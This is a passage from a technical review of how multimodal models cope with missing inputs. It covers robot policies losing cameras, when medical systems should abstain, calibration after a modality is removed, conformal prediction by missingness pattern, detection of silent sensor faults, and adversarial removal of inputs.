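With all cameras, π0.5 succeeded in 362 of the 900 scenes and GR00T in 405. The table shows how often the policies still succeeded in those scenes after losing cameras, averaged over tasks and the three interruption times. MINT is the remedy Jiang and colleagues propose.

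| Policy | Wrist camera lost | Third-person cameras lost | All cameras lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 28% | 47% | 12% |
| π0.5 with MINT | 28% | 62% | 24% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 27% | 31% | 9% |
| GR00T N1.5 with MINT | 55% | 56% | 25% |

The rows for π0.5 cover the 15 tasks that its original version could do at all. The published averages count the other three tasks as zero, which makes the original version look less robust than it was. Without those tasks, MINT gives π0.5 no average benefit when the wrist camera fails.

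Losing the single wrist camera hurt performance more on average than losing all the third-person cameras, but this varied greatly by task. When turning on a tap, π0.5 succeeded every time after an early loss of the third-person cameras and never after an early loss of the wrist camera. When closing a fridge, it succeeded 9% of the time after losing the third-person cameras early and 70% of the time after losing the wrist camera early.

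Some of the failures may be due to chance. A policy that solves fewer than half of all scenes will have solved some by luck, and any change partway through could make it fail those scenes. Interrupting the policy without removing a camera would show how often this happens.

MINT trains the policy on examples with missing cameras and blocks the network's attention to the empty slots. During use, it also predicts what the missing camera would show. For the wrist camera, it extends the motion in the last frames. For the third-person cameras, it uses a *world model*, a network that predicts future images from the robot's actions. MINT discards predictions that fail a set of checks, and it discards the world model's predictions after about three seconds.

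Most of the benefit came from training with missing cameras. Reconstructing the missing images added less, as it did in the emotion-recognition networks. The original GR00T had an overall score of 0.246 on a scale from 0 to 1. Extra training on complete data, together with image prediction, raised this to 0.351. Training with missing cameras but no image prediction raised it to 0.438, and adding prediction raised it to 0.462.

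MINT also raised GR00T's success rate with all cameras working, from 45% to 54%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that training with missing views may reduce the model's reliance on superficial cues. However, extra training on only complete data raised the rate to 53%, so most of the improvement probably came from training for longer.

They also cut off cameras on a real robot, an AgiBot G2, in four tabletop tasks. The version with MINT succeeded more often than the ordinary one whenever a camera was missing. However, the researchers caused the failures deliberately and ran only 10 trials per task and condition. All the tests removed cameras, so they don't show how a robot would cope without a touch or force sensor.

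### Documented failures

Real failures are much less well documented than simulated ones. In a survey of 354 papers by Wu and colleagues, the clearest case from a working machine is the Ingenuity helicopter's tilt sensor. That case shows a successful repair rather than a multimodal network giving a wrong answer. Wu and colleagues also mention early research on emotion recognition in which microphone noise or a blocked camera made some recordings unusable.

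Hou and colleagues cite a 2022 article for the claim that models that predict cancer survival assigned confident but wrong risk levels when an input was missing without warning. They describe possible effects on treatment but do not report that any patient was harmed.

None of these studies traces an accident or injury to a network that lost an input. This is only weak evidence of safety, because investigators may have no reason to check which inputs the network received if its wrong output looked normal.

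### Carry on or refuse to run?

Hou and colleagues argue that medical systems should *degrade gracefully*, meaning they should keep doing what the remaining inputs allow and report what is missing and how uncertain the result is. They object to systems that fill in missing data without notifying the user and then make a confident prediction.

Continuing to run a system with a missing sensor is easiest to justify when stopping is dangerous. A car that loses its lidar at speed still has to detect other vehicles to pull over. *MambaFusion* makes this argument for its own detector, claiming that it keeps essential safety margins after losing a sensor. But the evidence is a detection score, and keeping 67% of that score doesn't show that the car could stop safely. Refusing to run also has a drawback in medicine, where a system that requires complete data will least benefit patients at poorly equipped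 hospitals.

The case for refusing is strongest when the missing input is essential and there is time to obtain it. A hospital can often repeat a scan or ask a radiologist to draw the outline, and either is better than an outline of enhancing tumour from a network that received a blank contrast scan. Hou and colleagues say that a system should ideally abstain when all or nearly all of its inputs are missing. The case is similar for a robot arm that has lost every camera, because it can break things if it moves blindly. Even with MINT, GR00T finished only a quarter of the tasks it could otherwise do.

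The proposed system has two levels. A fast network handles routine cases, and a diffusion model generates the missing data for uncertain cases and high-stakes decisions such as planning surgery. Parts of the first level have been tested, but not the complete system. Since the second level can't add evidence about the patient, requesting the missing scan would be safer when the stakes are high.

Current benchmarks give developers little reason to build systems that stop when an input is missing. The robot benchmark counts only finished tasks, so a policy that halts safely scores the same as one that drops a glass. The driving and tumour scores also give no credit for withholding an answer.

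A system can decide separately whether to show each of its outputs. Without the contrast scan, the method of Tao and colleagues scored 90.2 for the whole tumour and 54.5 for enhancing tumour. It could show the doctor the outline of the whole tumour, withhold the outline of the enhancing tumour, and give the missing scan as the reason. Developers would have to decide in advance which inputs each output requires, and the separate scores for each combination of scans already provide much of the information they need.

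## Does a model's confidence fall when its evidence does?

Deciding whether to show an output, withhold it or ask for the missing scan requires a good estimate of how likely the output is to be right. When an informative input goes missing, a reliable system should on average become less certain. Many networks stay too certain, though some become less certain than they should.

### Why average confidence should fall

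A classifier's *confidence* is the probability it places on its top answer. Suppose a patient's notes make pneumonia 80% likely. A chest X-ray would raise that probability to 95% for three-quarters of such patients and lower it to 35% for the rest. For that second group, the top answer would become "no pneumonia" at 65%. Confidence is 80% for every patient without the X-ray and averages 0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 65% = 87.5% with it.

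Losing the X-ray lowers average confidence by 7.5 points. But for a quarter of the patients, confidence correctly rises from 65% to 80%, because their X-rays conflicted with the notes and that conflicting evidence is now missing.

The average can't rise for any ideal predictor. If T is a smaller set of inputs contained in a larger set S, then

$$\max_y p(y\mid x_T)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[\max_y p(y\mid x_S)\;\big|\;x_T\big],$$

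because the prediction from T is an average of the predictions from S, and the largest entry of an average never exceeds the average of the largest entries.

### How often confidence rises

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrating Multimodal Learning*, adopted the stricter principle that removing a modality should never increase confidence. They removed modalities from each test case one at a time, in random order, and counted how often confidence rose. For two classifiers designed for incomplete data, tested on five datasets, it rose in 2.8% to 44.4% of comparisons. The classifiers relied too heavily on different modalities in different cases, so giving one modality less weight everywhere would not have solved the problem.

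One remedy adds a penalty during training whenever removing a modality raises the model's confidence, equal to the size of the increase. The rate of such increases fell in all ten combinations of classifier and dataset, in one case from 39.2% to 8.4%.

A rate of zero is the wrong target, though, because the ideal predictor in the pneumonia example has a rate of 25%. Ma and colleagues support their principle by proving that more inputs carry at least as much information about the answer, but the proof is about averages. They do acknowledge that a model can rightly stay confident after losing a modality, so they penalise only increases in confidence. The rate also counts a rise of 0.1 points the same as a rise of 50.

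Li and colleagues apply their ranking penalty to the loss instead, and report that this also reduced calibration errors. The loss-based penalty would still penalise the ideal predictor in the pneumonia example, but in 12.5% of cases rather than 25%.

### Calibration error

To find out whether confidence is right, we have to compare it with how often the answers are correct. The usual measure, *expected calibration error*, sorts cases into bins of similar confidence and averages the mismatch:

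$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\big| ,$$

where bin b holds n_b of the n cases.

Suppose a model has 90% confidence in each of 100 cases. It gets 76 of the 80 complete cases right and 14 of the 20 that lack the image. Its overall accuracy is therefore 90%, which matches its confidence, so its calibration error is zero. But its accuracy is 95% on the complete cases and only 70% on those without the image, where its confidence is 20 points too high.

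*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction in Multimodal Clinical Condition Classification* (2026) shows, in real data, that a low overall calibration error can hide a large error in a subgroup. For one condition, a network that combined hospital records with chest X-rays had a calibration error of 2.3 points across all patients, but 24.9 points among those who had it. Using both inputs separated sick from healthy patients better than using either alone, but did not reliably improve calibration.

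The larger figure probably overstates the fault, because it comes from grouping patients by an outcome that nobody knows in advance. If 20% of similar patients have a condition, a model that gives each of them a 20% risk is perfectly calibrated, but its estimate is 80 percentage points too low for those who turn out to have it. Grouping patients by which inputs are missing avoids this problem, because missing inputs can be identified before the model makes a prediction.

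Few researchers have measured whether a model's confidence stays calibrated after an input is removed. According to *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities*, none of the missing-modality methods it reviews was evaluated this way.

### Answer sets with a guaranteed hit rate

*Conformal prediction* outputs a set of answers, or an interval for a number, and guarantees how often it contains the truth. The common "split" version works with any trained network:

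1. Set aside n labelled cases that played no part in training, and run the network on them.
2. Score each case by how wrong the network was, for example by the size of its error.
3. For a 90% guarantee, sort the scores and take number 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold. With 99 cases, this is the 90th smallest.
4. For a new case, output every answer whose score would not exceed the threshold.

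If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. A poor network produces larger sets, but their hit rate, called *coverage*, still reaches the target.

Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2023) proved in *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values* that this guarantee also holds when values are missing. The result applies to almost any method of filling in the values and to all three missingness mechanisms, provided that the calibration cases and the new case come from the same mixture of complete and incomplete cases. But the guarantee applies only to average coverage across that mixture. If a fifth of cases are incomplete, coverage of 95% on complete cases and 70% on incomplete ones still averages 90%.

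They worked out how much wider the intervals ought to be when the target is a weighted sum of normally distributed inputs plus noise. The shortest valid 90% interval has length

$$2\times 1.645\,\sqrt{\beta_{\text{mis}}^{\top}\,\Sigma_{\text{mis}\mid\text{obs}}\,\beta_{\text{mis}}+\sigma^2},$$

where β_mis holds the weights of the missing inputs, Σ measures how much those inputs still vary once the others are known, and σ² is the noise variance. One of their tests used three correlated inputs with weights of 1, 2 and −1. By this formula, the interval should be 14% longer without the first input and 47% longer without the second, which has the largest weight. An interval that kept its original length when the second input went missing would cover only about 74% of cases.

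With more inputs, coverage can be much lower for the worst patterns of missing values. In *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (Fan, Park and colleagues, 2025), a simulation with ten inputs had 1,024 possible patterns. Filling the gaps and applying one threshold gave 90.6% coverage overall, but coverage was below 90% for more than 100 patterns and 61.8% for the worst.

### Calibrating by missingness pattern

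The simplest repair is to use a separate threshold for each pattern of missing inputs. In *Conformal Calibration for Multi-Modal Regression with Missing Modalities*, Azizi (2026) took predictors trained on complete data and removed whole modalities by setting the text features, the image features or both to zero. The target coverage was 95%. "One threshold" is calculated from complete cases, and "matched threshold" from calibration cases with the same modality removed. SRED is a set of Swiss apartment listings with their rents, and IMDB-WIKI is a collection of face photographs with accompanying data.

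| Dataset and missing input | Coverage, one threshold | Coverage, matched threshold | Increase in interval width |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRED, text | 90.7% | 94.2% | 21% |
| SRED, images | 86.6% | 94.2% | 41% |
| SRED, both | 79.0% | 94.6% | 71% |
| IMDB-WIKI, text | 95.0% | 95.0% | 1% |
| IMDB-WIKI, images | 75.9% | 95.3% | 123% |

The matched threshold widened the intervals a lot where the missing input was informative and hardly at all where it wasn't. Azizi also tried a single threshold for all the incomplete versions. On IMDB-WIKI, the resulting intervals covered 99.8% of cases without text, where they were twice as wide as necessary, but only 93.4% of cases without images.

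Recalibration adjusts a network's uncertainty to match its errors, but it leaves the predictions unchanged, so they become no more accurate. In the Gaussian example, zeroing the image produces a misplaced and overconfident posterior. Recalibrated intervals would have the right coverage but would be 40% wider than the correct posterior's.

One threshold can also err in the other direction. *Conformal Fusion* tested a classifier on three datasets with a 90% target.

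| Dataset | One threshold, all inputs | One threshold, some missing | Separate thresholds, some missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVMNIST (images and sounds of digits) | 89.3% | 66.7% | 88.9% |
| CMU-MOSEI (opinion videos) | 87.9% | 94.3% | 89.6% |
| UR-FUNNY (humour in talks) | 90.2% | 95.1% | 90.1% |

With the single threshold, the prediction sets on AVMNIST included the right answer far too rarely when inputs were missing. On the other two datasets they included it more often than required, which suggests that the network's confidence fell by more than the missing evidence justified. The repair on AVMNIST made the answers much less useful, as the average set grew from 1.8 to 5.7 of the ten digits. However, the original sets were small partly because they left out the right answer too often.

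### When there are too many patterns

Setting a separate threshold for each pattern requires enough calibration cases with that pattern. A 95% threshold requires at least 19 cases per pattern, and *Conformal Fusion* recommends about 100 for a stable estimate. Four modalities have 15 patterns, so at 100 cases each, 1,500 would be enough if they were spread evenly across the patterns. At the same rate, nineteen modalities would require more than 52 million. *Fair Conformal Prediction for Incomplete Covariate Data* (2025) also notes that there may be very little data for any one pattern.

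Zaffran and colleagues avoid this problem by deleting inputs from the calibration cases. If a new patient has no blood-pressure reading, they delete blood pressure from the calibration patients too, rerun the network and compute the threshold from the new errors. One version discards calibration patients who lack any other input. Another keeps them, which retains more data but usually gives wider intervals. Their proof requires values to go missing completely at random, because a patient whose reading they deleted may differ from one who was too ill to have a reading taken.

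They also tested the method on 28,855 trauma patients, predicting their blood platelet levels on arrival at hospital. The ordinary method's coverage fell short of the 90% target for patients with *complete* data, and deleting inputs to match each patient raised it above 90%.

*Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction* extends the guarantee to all three missingness mechanisms. The method fills the gaps in the calibration cases, deletes inputs to match the new case's pattern of missing inputs, and reweights the resulting cases to resemble those that originally had that pattern. The guarantee requires the correct weights, which have to be estimated in practice. In the ten-input simulation, coverage for the worst pattern was already about 89% without reweighting, so most of the improvement came from matching the pattern.

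*Beyond Imputation* (Fan, Vo and colleagues, 2026) avoids imputation by letting the threshold vary with the mask and with features from decision trees, which can process missing values directly. One version guarantees coverage for every missingness pattern that appears in the calibration data and gives an approximate guarantee for other patterns. The method was tested on predicting how long patients would stay in intensive care from 300 inputs, with 50 missingness patterns in the test set. A comparison method that combined imputed values with a mask covered 89.0% of patients overall and less than 90% on 27 of the patterns. Its average shortfall across patterns was 4.9 points, compared with less than 0.5 for the tree-based method, at nearly the same interval width. The patterns with the worst coverage under the tree-based method were very rare in the calibration data.

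### Noticing that an input is gone

All these repairs need a correct mask. If a camera disconnects and its software reports this, the system can select the right threshold. If the software instead supplies zeros or repeats the last frame, the mask marks the camera as present, and the system uses the threshold for complete cases.

Azizi's single-threshold results show how this could affect users, because the predictors received zeros with no flag that inputs were missing. On IMDB-WIKI without images, an interval labelled 95% would contain the truth 76% of the time. Monitoring overall coverage would hardly reveal the fault, because if 2% of cases lost their images without anyone noticing, coverage over all cases would fall only from 95% to about 94.6%.

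Simple signal checks can catch many of these faults. A blank image has almost no variation between pixels. Each frame of a frozen video looks normal, but exact repeats suggest a fault because sensor noise makes a working camera's consecutive frames differ slightly even when nothing moves. Frame counters and timestamps from the sensor can also reveal a frozen stream without analyzing the images, but none of these checks would catch a lens covered in mud.

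A more general approach is to measure how far an input lies from the training data and flag the most unusual ones. This would catch a black photograph in a dataset of daylight scenes, but the method fails when the placeholder resembles an ordinary input. In the Gaussian example, zero is the most common image reading, so no check of that reading alone would flag it. Comparing it with the text value of 2 would help little, since genuine pairs with these values are not very unusual. A hospital system that replaces a missing blood pressure reading with an average has the same problem.

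Disagreement between modalities is another possible warning sign. Azizi trained a separate predictor for each modality and measured the standard deviation of their predictions. With all inputs present, the ordinary method covered only 92.3% of the cases with the most disagreement, and a separate threshold for those cases raised coverage to 94.8%. But if only one modality remains, the standard deviation is zero, so the measure indicates perfect agreement when the evidence is weakest. Azizi warns against comparing disagreement scores across different sets of available inputs.

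### When someone chooses what goes missing

So far the missing input has been a matter of chance or circumstance. A person who can block a camera or withhold a document will choose the removal that does the most damage. Let ℓ_S be the loss on a case when the inputs in S are missing. Then

$$\operatorname{average}_S\,\mathbb{E}[\ell_S]\;\le\;\max_S\,\mathbb{E}[\ell_S]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[\max_S\,\ell_S\big].$$

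The left side is the result under random removal, with every S equally likely. The middle is the result when an adversary removes the same inputs in every case, and the right side is the result when the adversary can choose which inputs to remove in each case.

Removing an input can do much more harm when an adversary chooses which one to remove than when the choice is random. Suppose a system answers all 100 cases correctly with both an image and text, but only 70 with either one alone. Removing one input at random in each case leaves 70 right answers on average. If the 30 errors without the image and the 30 without the text fall on different cases, an adversary who chooses case by case can leave only 40.

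Deliberate removal also undermines the coverage guarantees. A threshold may produce intervals that contain the true value in 90% of cases where the image is missing by chance, but an adversary can choose to remove the image only from cases where the resulting interval will miss. Similarly, if insurance applicants withhold test results that would count against them, a model that averages over typical results will underestimate their risk.

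*Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference* (2024) treats a missing modality as a form of attack, alongside small deliberate changes to the image. Removing the text did more damage than removing the image.

### Defences and their costs

Some defences try to prevent any one source from having too much influence. *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models* (2019) proposes training with a loss that balances the damage from corrupting each source, and a fusion layer that combines sources as an ensemble. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022) trains the network to identify the source that doesn't match the others, so that the fusion step can discount it. With only two sources, a mismatch can show that something is wrong but not which source to distrust.

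The confidence penalty from *Calibrating Multimodal Learning* also helped when inputs were corrupted. On CUB, a dataset of birds, heavy noise in one modality reduced accuracy to 71.2% without the penalty and 81.1% with it. Accuracy on clean data did not fall (87.0% without, 88.3% with), although the results varied by several points between runs. The main drawback is that training requires an extra pass through the network for each reduced set of inputs.

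In *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) estimate how vulnerable each modality is to attack and use those estimates to guide training. They report robustness improvements of 12.7%, 22.2% and 11.2% on three datasets. The attacks alter an input instead of removing it, so the gains may not carry over to a blocked sensor.

*Enhance Modality Robustness in Text-Centric Multimodal Alignment with Adversarial Prompting* (2024) tests models with some inputs removed. On the Petfinder dataset, performance fell by 10% with its method, compared with 22.5% for ordinary robust training and 26.2% for multimodal language models. These figures are averages over different combinations of missing inputs, so an adversary who chose the worst combination could cause a larger drop. The method also relies on a large language model, which adds computation.

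Full protection against a corrupted source can greatly reduce accuracy when the source is genuine. If an adversary in the Gaussian example could set the image to any value undetected, the estimate with the smallest worst-case error would ignore the image. Its mean squared error would be 0.50 whatever the adversary did, 51 times higher than when the system uses a genuine image. Clipping the image reading to a fixed range would keep more accuracy on genuine images but allow larger errors under attack. To do well in both situations, a defence must rely on overlap between the sources, on detecting the attack, or on limits to what the adversary can do.

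### What an evaluation should report

An evaluation of a system that may lose inputs should include the following:

- **Accuracy, calibration and coverage for each subset of inputs**, with the number of test cases. The worst subset should appear next to the average.
- **The size of the answer sets or intervals.** A system that always outputs every possible answer has perfect coverage and is useless.
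- **Separate results for declared and silent absence.** The second test should use the values that a failed sensor would really send, and give the detection rate together with the rate of false alarms.
- **How inputs went missing in the calibration data**, and whether the same process applies in use.
- **Performance against an adversary**, both when the same input is always missing and when the choice varies by case.

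Estimating worst-case coverage takes more data than estimating average coverage. Suppose a method has exactly 90% coverage on each of 1,023 patterns, and researchers test each pattern on 100 cases. The lowest observed coverage would typically be about 79% by chance alone. The researchers should either repeat the test on fresh cases from the worst pattern or give an error bar that accounts for the number of patterns tested.
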